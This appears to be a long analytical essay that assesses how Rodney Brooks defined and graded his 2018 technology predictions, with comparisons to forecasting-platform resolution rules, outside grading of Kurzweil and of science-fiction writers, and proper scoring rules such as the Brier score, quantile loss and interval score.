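| Prediction | No remote help allowed | Remote help allowed |
|---|---|---|
| First service, NET 2022 | Correct | Doubtful, because Waymo opened in Chandler in 2020 |
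| 10 cities, NET 2025 | Correct | Correct, because Waymo was in three cities |
| 50 cities, NET 2028 | Very likely correct | Very likely correct |
| Any two places in one city, NET 2032 | Still open | Probably wrong, unless the stopping places save it |

The Chandler result depends on whether a suburb of Phoenix is a "major US city" and whether such a small service was meaningful. Brooks could reasonably answer no to both. The San Francisco result is harder to dismiss. He relaxed the definition for a prediction that would almost certainly still have been correct, but kept the strict definition for one that might have failed under the looser one.

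### The "next big thing"

Brooks predicted a "next big thing" in AI (NET 2023, BY 2027) that would be "generally agreed upon" and go "beyond deep learning". He added in a comment that someone was already working on it, that papers about it already existed, and that people would claim the title for many technologies before 2023 but none of those claims would work out.

In a January 2021 post, Brooks wrote that he saw no real candidates. He compared GPT-3, a language model OpenAI had released the year before, to a ouija board, in which people see whatever they wish. He expected its random rants to keep it out of any serious product. One reader complained in a comment that Brooks was attacking press hype and ignoring how such models improved as they grew.

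A year later, Brooks warned that mere derivatives of deep learning would probably earn him a bad grade. He was referring to transformers, the kind of network behind GPT-3, and two related ideas. In January 2023, when ChatGPT was already famous, he thought researchers might be converging on "neuro-symbolic" AI, which combines neural networks with older symbol-based methods.

By January 2024, Brooks was calling ChatGPT and similar systems the "indisputable next big thing". He declared his prediction correct and pointed out that the main paper behind the systems had appeared in 2017, before his list.

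There is a good case for that grade. The phrase "generally agreed upon" makes the prediction partly a claim about opinion, and by the end of 2023 hardly anyone doubted that language models were the biggest thing in AI. Brooks observed that it was the first year he had heard politicians around the world talk about artificial intelligence. He had written in 2022 that neural networks had already been the next big thing three times, so a new kind of neural network could presumably be the next big thing again. In January 2023, before he said his prediction had come true, he had argued that ChatGPT contained much more than an ordinary deep network.

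The case against the grade rests on the words "beyond deep learning", because language models are deep learning. Brooks said so himself when he called transformers a front end to it, and in January 2026 he again described language models as built on the same sorts of networks with many more layers. People generally agreed that ChatGPT was big, but not that it went beyond deep learning.

Brooks's comment that early claims to the title would fail also did badly. By January 2022 he was complaining of tremendous hype about large language models, so people were claiming the title for them before 2023, and by his own verdict that claim worked out. When he declared victory, he mentioned the existing papers but not this part of the comment. The existing papers don't prove much either. When a reader asked in 2019 which papers he meant, he replied that tens of thousands of AI papers appear every year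 and nobody could know which line of work would succeed. With that many papers, almost any winner would have had one before 2018.

The grade is too generous. In 2022, before he knew what would happen, Brooks said that derivatives of deep learning would probably earn him a bad grade, and a derivative arrived. He could have marked NET 2023 correct and left BY 2027 open, since something that goes beyond deep learning could still appear before the end of 2027. He deserves some credit for expecting a major change in AI at about that time, but the prediction he published was more specific.

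### What investors and reporters believed

Brooks also graded predictions about other people's opinions, which are even harder to check. One was that venture capitalists would realize, no earlier than 2021, that an investment needed more than "X + Deep Learning" to pay off, where X could be any product or industry.

This was the first prediction Brooks admitted had failed, even though he had said in 2018 that nobody could date such a change exactly. He called it "hot headed" but didn't name a fund, a deal or a survey to show that investors had changed their minds before 2021.

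In January 2022 he complained that "massive funding" had gone in the past year to two startups, Wayve and Waabi, that were trying to solve self-driving almost entirely through learning, a nearly perfect example of "X + Deep Learning". Three years later he wrote that hype was distorting where venture capital goes. These remarks don't settle whether the prediction came true, because many investors can become wiser while others don't, and he never specified whether he meant some investors, most of them or all of them.

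Brooks graded himself more harshly here than the evidence required, which counts against the idea that he always grades in his own favor. That doesn't make the grade reliable, because nobody could have shown he was wrong if he had marked the prediction correct on the same day.

Brooks was more generous with his prediction that the popular press would start running stories that the era of deep learning was over, BY 2020. In January 2020 he wrote that opinion writers were saying this but reporters weren't quite there. A year later, on the day the deadline expired, he marked the prediction correct, citing an article in The Economist headlined "An understanding of AI's limitations is starting to sink in". This lowered his original standard, since the article reported disappointment with AI rather than the end of an era. Brooks himself described it as recognizing that deep learning had been "oversold".

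### Flying cars

"Flying car" caused fewer problems because Brooks's 2018 definition requires a vehicle that also drives on roads and needs no pilot's license. Since then, companies and journalists have increasingly used the term for electric aircraft that take off vertically and can't drive. In 2021 Brooks complained that they had "perverted" the term's meaning.

The definition began to matter when companies started selling such machines, well before Brooks's NET 2036 date for flying cars to go on sale. In October 2025 the Wall Street Journal announced that flying cars were here, after one of its writers flew the Pivotal Helix, a single-seat aircraft that sells for $190,000. According to Brooks, the writer needed seven days of training, vomited repeatedly, and wore a surplus flight suit to protect his clothes. The Helix can fly only over private farmland or water. In July 2026 Brooks reported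 that the head of a company making a single-seater had told him about six sales to wealthy people at $4 million each.

Brooks's prediction would arguably have failed about ten years early if "flying car" meant any small aircraft that a rich person can buy. Under his 2018 definition it clearly hasn't failed, because these aircraft have no wheels and can't move on the ground after landing. He published that definition with the prediction, so he didn't add the requirement afterward.

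In July 2026 he used flying cars as one of his two examples of "hemming and hawing", which is odd because that verdict is for cases where the predicted event seems to have happened. Here his definition already gives a clear answer, and the prediction remains open.

### When he chose each reading, and whom it favored

Brooks has settled vague terms in at least seven ways:

| Method | Example | When he chose it | Whom it favored |
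|---|---|---|---|
| Define the term at the start | A flying car must also drive on roads | January 2018 | Brooks |
| Follow the literal wording | No driverless freeway lane opened before 2021 | January 2018 | Brooks, until he changed the color |
| Clarify before the date | Driverless rules out remote operation | January 2019 | Brooks |
| Appeal to the original purpose | Remote advice counts because it costs money | January 2021, after Waymo opened in Chandler | Brooks |
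| Decide when grading | Investors, the press and the next big thing | On the day of the grade | Brooks, except on investors |
| Add a middle grade | Waymo in San Francisco | January 2025, after the service opened | Brooks |
| Accept a changed meaning | Remote help allowed in the 50 cities | July 2026, before the date | His critics, at little risk to him |

Most of the choices in the table favor Brooks, but that alone isn't evidence of bias. A careful definition helps anyone who predicts an event "no earlier than" a given date, because it excludes things that only resemble the event. Brooks's definition of a flying car helps him, but it is fair because readers could have objected to it in 2018.

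The choices he made after seeing the outcome deserve more suspicion. He read "the next big thing" and "the popular press" loosely, which helped him meet a BY date, and he introduced the middle grade when a strict reading was not enough to make a NET date look good. Other late choices hurt him, including his grade on investors and his decision about conversational agents. He had expected an agent with long-term memory to be in wide use in 2025. By January 2024 people could talk to ChatGPT aloud, and he could have called that close enough. But he kept the memory requirement, and in January 2026 he wrote that he had been too optimistic.

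### The charge that he moved the standard

Someone looking only at the taxi verdicts could accuse Brooks of raising the standard whenever a company came close to meeting it. He objected to remote workers after companies removed the safety driver, and then objected that the service was tiny after they opened it to the public. A reader commenting under the 2021 scorecard made a mild complaint of this kind about one of Brooks's nine questions, which asked whether a passenger could talk to the car. The reader couldn't see why a self-driving car needed that. Brooks replied that self-driving didn't require it, but that taxi passengers often need to change their directions.

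He generally answers that the companies changed the standard. In 2021 he joked that when he was a boy, "three or four years ago", a self-driving car was one that drove itself. By 2025 he was calling the change a "bait and switch", because the companies had promised cars that needed no human help and were delivering cars with hidden human helpers. In January 2026 he added that everyone had implicitly meant level 4, the level on the industry's automation scale at which no human has to take over while the car stays within its permitted area and weather.

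He excluded remote operation in January 2019, before Waymo opened its taxis to the public, so he didn't invent that objection to deny the company credit. His appeal to level 4 is weaker, because he didn't include it in the 2018 tables and a person who tells a stuck car to go around a truck hasn't obviously taken over the driving. He concedes that this is different from a driver putting their hands back on the wheel.

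The companies' change of language also doesn't explain why Brooks used the old meaning of "driverless" for his San Francisco prediction and the new one for the 50 cities. Both choices leave him without a failure. Under the old meaning, Waymo hasn't beaten his "no earlier than 2032" date for San Francisco and he doesn't need a middle grade, while under the new meaning he was probably wrong by eight years.

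## Written criteria, outside judges and a fixed record

Brooks writes his predictions, interprets their terms and grades them himself. On forecasting platforms, somebody writes the resolution criteria before anyone forecasts, other people make the forecasts, and the platform or a panel decides what happened. Under that system, people would have argued in 2018 about what "driverless" meant, before anyone knew which meaning would help Brooks.

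### What a platform writes down

The forecasting site Metaculus favors questions whose answers are not a matter of opinion. It rejects "When will the United States collapse?" as ambiguous, and prefers to ask what score the country will get in the 2050 edition of Freedom in the World, an annual report on political rights. Anyone will be able to look up the score, but it is only a stand-in, since a country could lose many points without collapsing.

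Metaculus' *Question Writing* tells authors to make a question's title match its criteria and to move tedious details into the fine print. Before the question opens, reviewers use a checklist to confirm that the title matches the criteria exactly. They also check that the question avoids predicting an individual's death, a test that would probably exclude a literal "not in my lifetime".

Brooks's prediction that electric cars will reach 30% of US car sales no earlier than 2027 is among his clearest, yet it lacks most of what a platform would require:

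| Part | What Brooks wrote in 2018 | What full criteria would add |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Nothing | A named sales report, and which revision of it counts |
| Threshold | 30% of US car sales | Whether 30% in one quarter is enough, or only in a whole year |
| Edge cases | Nothing | Whether hybrids count, and whether pickup trucks are cars |
| Judge | Brooks | Someone who made no forecast |
| Annulment | Nothing | What happens if the report stops appearing |

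"Hit 30%" could describe a single good quarter or a full year. If sales had kept growing as they did in 2022, they might have passed 30% in one quarter of 2026 but not over the whole year, and Brooks would have had to choose which counted. He didn't settle whether hybrids counted until January 2026, when he explained that he had meant battery-electric cars. By then sales were so low that the choice made no difference to him.

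Under its competition rules, Metaculus also has sole discretion over every final resolution, and it can annul a question or declare it ambiguous. That power is broad, but Metaculus is not judging its own forecast.

An annulment rule matters most when something unforeseen happens. In January 2021, Brooks refused to accept Covid as an excuse for anyone's failed 2020 predictions. He argued that forecasters are too optimistic because they underestimate the unexpected, and that a pandemic is no better an excuse than a market that didn't like the product. His rule is sensible for predictions about how long technology takes, but it also favors forecasters whose predictions mostly fail when events happen earlier than predicted. It is therefore better to adopt the rule before a surprise than after one.

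### An AI milestone made of four tests

In 2020 Metaculus opened a question titled *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* Nobody could agree on when an AI system becomes "weakly general", so the author replaced the phrase with four tests that a single system has to pass:

- a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, which was for a chatbot that judges could not tell from a person in a text conversation
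- a score of at least 90% on a hard set of Winograd schemas, which are sentences where the reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to
- a score at the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the US college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data
- exploring all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play

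The author also ruled out a bundle of specialized programs. The system has to be unified enough, for example, to explain its reasoning on an exam problem. A demonstration or a credible statement from the developers is enough to resolve the question. If people disagree, the author chooses two AI experts, and the three of them decide by majority vote.

These criteria are far more specific than anything on Brooks's list, and the numbers are easy to check, but two of the conditions have become hard to judge. The Loebner competition was last held in 2019 and nobody ever won the silver prize, so a judge has to guess what its organizers would have accepted. A company that trains a model on much of the internet would also have trouble showing that the data contained fewer than ten SAT exams, so a system could fail on that condition even if it were far better at mathematics than the question requires.

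Because one system has to pass all four tests, the question can't resolve until the last test is passed, which favors anyone who says "no earlier than". A skeptic could be right for years because nobody had tried to train a leading model on an Atari game from 1984, just as Brooks was right about a freeway lane because nobody was building it. Judging by the headline, the skeptic would still seem to have been right about general AI.

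### Disputes that careful wording did not prevent

In January 2026 traders on Polymarket, a prediction market, disagreed about the meaning of "invade". They had bet on whether the United States would invade Venezuela by various dates, and the rules defined an invasion as a military offensive intended to establish control over any part of the country. On 3 January US forces captured President Nicolás Maduro in Caracas and flew him out of the country. President Trump then said that the United States would "run" Venezuela. Traders who had bet on an invasion expected to be paid, but Polymarket decided that a raid to seize Maduro did not qualify by itself.

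The definition excluded some cases in advance, such as a naval blockade, but it depended on what the US government intended. Trump's statement suggested that the aim was control, while the troops' quick departure suggested a raid. Chronomancy's *The Resolution Problem* argues that no wording can anticipate every edge case, and doesn't blame careless drafting. It groups the dispute with a 2025 market on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had worn a suit.

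A strict rule about sources can cause the opposite problem, where everyone knows what happened but the criteria require a different answer. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* calls such criteria well specified but misaligned. Its example is a market on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea launched one, but the market resolved to "no" because the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which never came.

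A skeptic with a "no earlier than" date would have won that market on a technicality. Something similar could happen when a prediction depends on a company's announcement. If a "driverless" service counted only once its operator published its rate of human intervention, the operator could keep a "no earlier than" prediction correct indefinitely by withholding the rate.

Writers can also leave some decisions for later. *Systematizing Epistemics*, an essay on the forum LessWrong about resolving forecasts, contrasts "front-loading", where the author writes the details at the start, with "back-loading", where the author states general principles and a procedure for settling details as they come up. The Metaculus question about AI does both, since it has numerical thresholds and a panel of three.

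In 2016, two people bet on whether restaurants would regularly sell a dish made mainly from cultured meat, which is grown from animal cells, for less than $100. Near the end of 2021 the answer was still unclear because they had not defined "regularly", "sell" or "restaurant". They resolved the bet by back-loading, choosing an arbiter who made the terms more precise and settled the dispute. Both bettors had to accept the arbiter, a step that a forecaster grading alone does not need.

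The quality of the judge then matters as much as the wording. Polymarket refers disputes to holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA, who vote on the outcome. Chronomancy attributes two of the five disputes it examines to manipulation, on the grounds that buying enough votes cost less than the market was worth. Nobody would pay to change a grade on Brooks's blog, but Brooks alone decides the grades, and his reputation is at stake.

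Publishing past rulings can make a judge more predictable. Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents* collects earlier UMA decisions to help traders interpret cases that the written rules don't cover. It tells them to read the market's criteria first and warns that interpretations may change. A similar list would have helped readers of Brooks's taxi predictions ask why remote help disqualified a service in one row but not in another.

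Requiring precise criteria can discourage people from making predictions. *Ambiguity in Prediction Market Resolution is Harmful*, another LessWrong discussion, includes the case of a market on the US national debt where traders lost money over the wording. One participant found questions on the rival site Manifold much too vague, but thought that many people wouldn't write questions at all if they had to be as precise as on Metaculus. Brooks might not have published 43 rows if each had needed a page of detailed criteria. He could still have written fuller criteria for the ten or so that depend most on a disputed word.

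### Kurzweil's grade and the volunteers' grades

Most published predictions never had criteria like these, so the alternative is to ask outsiders to grade them despite their loose wording. The inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecasts are the best test case, because both he and other people have graded them. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described the world of 2009, 2019 and later years in dozens of short statements. Some were specific enough to be plainly wrong, such as the claim that by 2009 people would dictate most text to a computer.

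Kurzweil published his own assessment in 2010. He counted 147 predictions for 2009 and graded 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and three wrong. Adding the first two groups gave him a success rate of 86%. "Essentially correct" meant that the prediction was off by a year or two. On Brooks's scale, a BY prediction is wrong if the event misses the date by a year, so counting the "essentially correct" group as successes adds eight percentage points to Kurzweil's rate.

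Stuart Armstrong, who also tested the Maes-Garreau law, recruited volunteers through LessWrong to grade the same forecasts. For the 2019 predictions he gave them five categories: true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false and false. The results were much worse than Kurzweil's own:

| Grader | Year predicted | Number of statements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2010 | 2009 | 147 | 86% correct or essentially correct |
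| Armstrong's volunteers, 2013 | 2009 | 172 | About as many right as wrong |
| Armstrong's volunteers, 2020 | 2019 | 105 | More than half simply false |

The first two rows concern the same book and the same year, but they aren't perfectly comparable because Armstrong divided the text into 25 more statements than Kurzweil did. If a sentence contains one correct claim and two incorrect ones, a grader might call it partly correct as a single prediction but record two failures after splitting it. Still, the splitting would have to be very uneven to lower the score from 86% to roughly half, so Kurzweil's generous grading of his own predictions probably explains much of the gap.

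In the 2020 exercise, 34 volunteers returned grades, and 24 of them graded all 105 statements. The volunteers made 3,078 assessments in total, or about 29 per statement. Armstrong asked them to judge the world as it was in 2019, because by the time they graded, the pandemic had temporarily changed how people worked and traveled.

With that many graders, the spread of their answers also matters, because an average of "cannot decide" could mean that everyone was unsure, or that half the volunteers thought the statement true and half thought it false. In the second case the wording supports two readings, and a single grader would have hidden that by choosing one. If 30 people graded Brooks's list, they would presumably agree that Virgin Galactic flew people in December 2018, but they would probably split over whether venture capitalists had "figured out" deep learning before 2021.

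Volunteers have their own leanings, and readers of a forum about AI and rationality are not a random sample, but none of them had written the predictions. It is fair to conclude that an author's grade can be far above what outsiders would give, but not that every author inflates by the same amount. Brooks has marked some of his own predictions down when the wording allowed a better grade, and we can't tell from Kurzweil's record how outsiders would grade Brooks.

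### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Arb Research, a small consultancy, graded older predictions by three science-fiction writers in 2022. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, had asked for the work because he wanted to know how well thoughtful people had done at predicting technology decades ahead. He chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because they were famous for their fiction, not for having been right. Arb used what they had written about the real future:

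| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Correct, ignoring ambiguous | Correct, out of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 13 | 22 | 7 | 37% | 31% |

Arb graded about one prediction in six as ambiguous and left those out of its main percentage, which raises each writer's result by six to nine percentage points. Kurzweil's "essentially correct" and Brooks's "hemming and hawing" are also middle grades, but Kurzweil counted his as a success, while Brooks's keeps an apparent failure from being recorded as one.

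Arb also rated how difficult each prediction had been, from things that were already widely known to things that no existing trend suggested. Without such a rating, writers could raise their percentage of correct predictions by making obvious ones, such as that people would still drive cars. But difficulty is harder to judge than whether a prediction came true, because a grader in 2022 who knows that a technology succeeded has to imagine how unlikely it seemed in 1964.

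### The date that changed in Brooks's record

Written criteria and honest judges are of little use if the prediction itself changes between the day it was made and the day someone grades it. Brooks promised not to edit his 2018 post, and he has kept it online. Each annual scorecard reprints the tables, however, and the changed date for the first driverless taxi service can be traced through them:

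| Edition | Date printed | How Brooks described the tables |
|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | NET 2022 | The original |
| January 2019 | NET 2022 | Copied from the original, with one typo fixed |
| January 2020 | NET 2022 | Copied from the 2019 edition |
| January 2021 | NET 2022 | Copied from the 2020 edition |
| January 2022 | NET 2021 | Copied from the 2021 edition, with comments added |
| January 2023 | NET 2021 | Copied from the 2022 edition |
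| January 2024 | NET 2021 | Only the fourth column changes |
| January 2026 | NET 2021 | First three columns unchanged since 2018 |
| July 2026 | NET 2021 | "Original dates" |

Brooks's 2026 statement that he had never changed the first three columns is therefore wrong, though he probably believed it. He also overlooked the typo disclosed in Brooks (2019), an "on" that should have been "and" in a row about taxis in two neighborhoods.

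The wrong date is probably a copying error. In the January 2022 edition, Brooks marked the taxi prediction correct and changed the color of the freeway-lane prediction two rows above it, which is dated NET 2021. Copying the colored date from that row to the taxi row would produce this mistake. Nothing in the scorecards suggests that he moved the date on purpose.

The slip could have changed the grade only if a qualifying service had started during 2021, because that would have made NET 2022 wrong but not NET 2021. The closest candidate came late that year, when Cruise made its first driverless pickup in San Francisco. Brooks noted that the passenger was a Cruise employee and two other employees talked to him through the car. Few people would call that a taxi service, so the prediction gets the same grade with either date. A reader who thinks Waymo's 2020 service in Chandler counted would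 mark both versions wrong.

The 2022 scorecard contains a second wrong date, this time in the text. Brooks had predicted that "a few handfuls" of paying customers would take suborbital flights no earlier than 2020. After six people paid for seats in 2021, he wrote that this was still too few and that his prediction of "no earlier than 2022" was correct. The table still had the right date, but he had probably looked at the next row, about weekly flights, which begins with NET 2022.

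This mistake didn't alter the grade either, since nobody had paid for such a flight before 2020. It made the test harder for him. If 20 customers had flown in 2021, he would have been wrong by the date in his text but right by the date in his table. The taxi mistake had made a prediction easier to satisfy, so the two mistakes went in opposite directions, as one would expect from carelessness.

Other outdated text copied from earlier scorecards supports the same conclusion. The 2021 scorecard says that no prediction has yet turned red, although Brooks admits in the same post that he was too pessimistic about venture capitalists. The 2022 scorecard gives the number of correct predictions as five, a figure that first appeared in 2019. In 2023 Brooks counted 14, four of them new, so the 2022 figure should have been about ten.

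Brooks also seems to have overlooked a due date. His prediction about paying suborbital customers could have been marked correct on 1 January 2020, but that day he wrote that no target dates in space had been hit or missed, and he left his count of correct predictions at five. An outside record-keeper who checked the due dates would have caught this and raised his score.

Parallel Forecast's *Guidelines* apply version numbering, a method from software development, to a shared dictionary of terms for forecasting questions, so that people can tell which conditions applied when they made a forecast. A small correction, such as fixing "on" to "and", changes the last part of the number. An incompatible change, such as moving a date from 2022 to 2021, raises the first part, so anyone comparing the numbers of two editions can see that the terms changed incompatibly.

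Version numbers would not reveal a loose retelling, which can matter more than a wrong digit. Brooks's table still contains his full prediction of a "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning". But when he summarized it in January 2026, he said he had predicted "something new and big" that everyone would accept as such, and left out "beyond deep learning". Language models do not meet that condition, and a reader who saw only the summary would have no reason to question the grade.

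## How to score a list of date brackets

Even if every row has settled wording, an outside judge and an unaltered date, someone still has to combine the grades into a score. The hit rate is the share of graded predictions marked correct, such as the 86% Kurzweil gave himself. It is the obvious choice, but on a list of mostly "no earlier than" (NET) dates, the easiest way to raise it is to make weaker predictions.

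### Why cautious dates score better

Imagine 20 inventions that don't exist yet. Each has a 2% chance of arriving in any year if it hasn't arrived already, and none affects the others. A forecaster who knows all this still has to decide how far ahead to set the NET dates:

| NET dates set | Chance that each holds | Expected hits out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year ahead | 98% | 19.6 |
| 2 years ahead | 96% | 19.2 |
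| 10 years ahead | 82% | 16.3 |
| 32 years ahead | 52% | 10.5 |

The forecaster knows the same amount in each case. Readers learn far more from the ten-year dates, which cover eight more years than the two-year dates, but the ten-year list has about three fewer hits. Dates set 32 years ahead, as Brooks's NIML ("not in my lifetime") dates were, would hold only about half the time. A forecaster can get a high hit rate by predicting only that nothing will arrive before next year.

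A proper scoring rule removes that temptation because forecasters expect their best score when they state what they believe. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery 2005, published in a journal in 2007) gives such rules for probabilities, quantiles and intervals. The hit rate isn't proper when forecasters choose their own dates. Someone asked for the date before which an event has a 10% chance of happening would expect more hits by giving the earlier date with a 1% chance.

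Letting somebody else choose the dates only partly solves the problem. A forecaster then gets a point whenever the outcome they thought more likely happens, so being 51% sure earns as much as being 99% sure. Gneiting and Raftery classify this rule as proper but not strictly proper, meaning that no answer has a higher expected score than the forecaster's honest one, but many others have the same expected score.

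### The "nothing changes" baseline

A baseline is a simple forecast that a good forecaster should beat. For a list of inventions, the simplest baseline is "nothing changes", which predicts that none of the events will ever happen. For any NET date, both the baseline and the forecaster predict that the event won't happen before then, so they always get the same grade. A list of NET dates therefore can't have a better hit rate than "nothing changes", however well its author understands the technology.

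By 1 January 2026, 17 of Brooks's 36 "no earlier than" (NET) dates had arrived. By his own account, only the one about venture capitalists had failed. That gives him 16 hits out of 17, or 94%, counting the freeway lane, whose date did hold. A forecast that nothing would change would have received the same score.

Brooks can beat the "nothing changes" baseline only on his BY dates. Four of the BY dates about machines are decided or nearly so. Brooks was right that a private company would launch people on a suborbital flight by the end of 2018 and that a US rocket would carry people into orbit by the end of 2021. The baseline is right on the other two, because a second company did not carry people into orbit by the end of 2022 and weekly suborbital flights will not start by the end of 2026. Over all 21 dates, Brooks and the baseline each have 18 hits. Brooks does better on his BY dates about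 what people think of AI, but those grades depend heavily on wording.

Gneiting and Raftery describe a standard way to report such comparisons, called a skill score:

(forecaster's score − baseline's score) ÷ (perfect score − baseline's score)

It equals 1 for a perfect forecaster, 0 for one who only matches the baseline, and less than 0 for one who does worse. For the 21 dates it is (18 − 18) ÷ (21 − 18), or 0.

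That zero is harsh, because hardly anyone in 2018 was arguing that nothing would change. Brooks was arguing with companies that had announced dates, and the forecasts he collected from them kept failing, so he would score very well against a baseline of "companies will do what they say". Weather forecasters often use the historical average for the day as their baseline. The equivalent here would be a record of how long past inventions took. Someone would have to assemble it, but it would be harder to beat than the company schedules and fairer than "nothing changes".

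Two forecasters' scores can also be compared directly only if they answered the same questions. Brooks's 94% doesn't show that he is a better forecaster than Kurzweil, who mostly predicted that things would happen. Someone who always predicted no change would have scored badly on Kurzweil's list.

### Rows that succeed or fail together

Because the 20 imaginary inventions were independent, NET dates set ten years ahead would all hold only 1.8% of the time. A perfect record would therefore be good evidence that the true yearly chance was lower than 2%.

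Now suppose that all 20 need the same breakthrough, which has a 2% chance of coming in any year, and arrive as soon as it does. The expected number of hits is still 16.3, but the forecaster has an 82% chance of getting all 20 right and otherwise gets none, so a perfect record is no stronger evidence of skill than one correct prediction.

Brooks's predictions are only partly independent of each other. Six of his 17 "no earlier than" dates that have arrived concern self-driving vehicles, and most of the six could have failed together if the technology had worked as well as its makers promised. Counting those six as a single test leaves 12 tests, of which he passed 11. His hit rate barely changes, but it is based on less evidence than 17 separate tests would provide.

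Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) faced the same difficulty in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, with 888,328 forecasts about world politics that 1,832 people made in a tournament between 2011 and 2015. Many of the forecasts concerned the same event, so the researchers averaged the scores for each question and treated the 380 questions as their sample. A grader could do the same with Brooks's predictions about driverless vehicles. It would be best to form the groups before the outcomes are known, because a grader who knows them could put all the failures in one group.

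### The Brier score for a stated probability

If a forecaster gives a percentage, the usual grade is the Brier score. In the form used by scoringutils, a software package for evaluating forecasts, it is

(p − y)²

where p is the stated probability, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Gneiting and Raftery's version adds a second square for the opposite outcome and reverses the sign, which doesn't affect who wins.

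Suppose that one forecaster gives an invention a 10% chance of arriving before 2028 and another gives it 40%:

| Stated chance | Score if it arrives before 2028 | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |

A single event is weak evidence of which forecaster is better, since the first could have been right about the odds and unlucky. Twenty such inventions allow a clearer comparison. If two of the 20 arrive in time, saying 10% each time gives an average score of 0.09, and saying 40% gives 0.18. If eight arrive, the averages are 0.33 and 0.24. The two forecasters tie if five arrive.

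Exaggerating a probability worsens the expected score under this rule, where lower is better. Someone who believes an event has a 10% chance expects a score of 0.09 by saying 10%, 0.10 by saying 0%, and 0.18 by saying 40%.

The Brier score alone doesn't fix the problem with the ten-year dates, however. In the example of the 20 inventions, an honest forecaster would give each a 4% chance of arriving within two years and an 18% chance within ten. The expected Brier scores are 0.038 and 0.149, so the ten-year forecasts still look worse, because their outcomes are harder to predict. Always forecasting 0% ("nothing changes") gives expected scores of 0.040 and 0.183. Measured against that baseline, the honest forecasts have skill scores of 0.04 over two years and 0.18 over ten, so the more informative ten-year list now ranks higher.

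Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally not proper, even when the underlying score is, so a forecaster may gain a little by reporting probabilities that differ from the ones they believe. For the Brier score, this gain becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows. A dozen independent tests may be too few, which is a reason to publish the plain scores as well.

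### The quantile loss for a NET date

A NET date can be read as a 10% quantile, meaning the date with a 10% chance of being beaten. The matching grade is the quantile loss, which depends on how far the event is from the date:

- If the event comes after the date, the loss is 0.1 × the number of years between them.
- If the event comes before the date, the loss is 0.9 × the number of years between them.

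For a quantile at another level, that level replaces 0.1 and one minus that level replaces 0.9. A 25% quantile uses 0.25 and 0.75.

| Event comes at the start of | Loss for NET 2020 | Loss for NET 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| 2040 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

If the event comes in 2040, both dates count as hits, but NET 2028 gets the better score because it is more informative. If the event comes in 2026, NET 2028 is two years too late and gets a large penalty.

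With these two weights, forecasters get the best expected score by giving the dates they believe. Moving a NET date a year later reduces the penalty by 0.1 if the event comes after the new date, and increases it by 0.9 if the event comes before the old one. When the chance of an early arrival is exactly 10%, the expected reduction (90% of 0.1) equals the expected increase (10% of 0.9). If the date is earlier or later than that point, moving it towards the point lowers the expected penalty. Under the hit rate, by contrast, moving a NET date later can only worsen the score.

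Calculating the quantile loss requires the date of the event, not just whether the prediction came true. This is a problem for the prediction about venture capitalists, because nobody knows when they changed their minds. The loss is 0.9 if they did so at the start of 2020 and almost zero if they did so in the last week of December 2020.

### The interval score for a window

A window can be read as an 80% interval, with a 10% chance of a miss on each side. The interval score charges for the width of the window and adds a penalty if the event misses it:

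width in years + (2 ÷ α) × years by which the event misses the window

Here α is the chance of a miss, which is 0.2 for an 80% interval, so each year outside the window adds 10 to the penalty. Brooks's window for the "next big thing" in AI runs from the start of 2023 to the end of 2027. The penalty is 5 if the event comes inside the window. If the event came at the start of 2030, two years late, the penalty would be 5 + 10 × 2 = 25.

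A forecaster who doubled the window, to the end of 2032, would get a penalty of 10 in either case. Extending the window by another year always adds 1 to the penalty, but removes 10 if the event comes after the new end date, so it lowers the expected penalty only while the chance of that is above 10%.

Gneiting and Raftery demonstrated the score with computer-generated data whose next value was sometimes easy to predict and sometimes hard. They made 100,000 forecasts with each of three methods, all aiming for 95% intervals:

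| Method | Hit rate | Average width | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct interval for each situation | 95.01% | 4.00 | 9.55 |
| Same interval every time | 95.08% | 5.45 | 16.09 |
| Narrowest intervals on average | 94.98% | 3.79 | 10.64 |

The hit rate can't distinguish between the three methods, and the average width would favor the last one, whose interval shrinks to a single point when the next value is most uncertain. Only the interval score ranks the correct method first. A forecaster could similarly game a list of windows by giving wide ones for predictable inventions and far too narrow ones for the rest.

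### Events that have not happened yet

Most of the events on Brooks's list haven't happened, and some never will. The quantile loss for an event that never happens would be infinite. Leaving those events out isn't a good solution either.

If the 20 inventions all have NET dates ten years ahead, then five years in, about two will have arrived too soon. The other 18 rows can't be marked correct until their dates come, so the hit rate among graded rows would be zero, although the final figure should be about 82%. BY dates cause the opposite error, because before the deadline a row can turn out right but can't yet turn out wrong.

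Kvamme and Borgan (2019), in *The Brier Score under Administrative Censoring*, found this problem in real data. They predicted how long customers of a music streaming service would keep their subscriptions, but the records stopped on 29 January 2017, when many customers were still subscribed. One method ignored customers whose records stopped too early, which made it overestimate how many people leave. It still scored better over long periods than a method that handled those customers correctly, because the usual version of the Brier score had a similar bias.

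Their remedy works when the cut-off date for each case is known. A five-year score then includes all the cases that could have been followed for five years, and only those. A customer who left after one year doesn't count if the records would have stopped after three. For a list of predictions, this means grading all the NET 2027 rows together when 2027 begins, including any that failed years before. Predictions added later need their own start date, so the five that Brooks made in 2025 about 2026 through 2035 shouldn't count in a ten-year score of the 2018 list.

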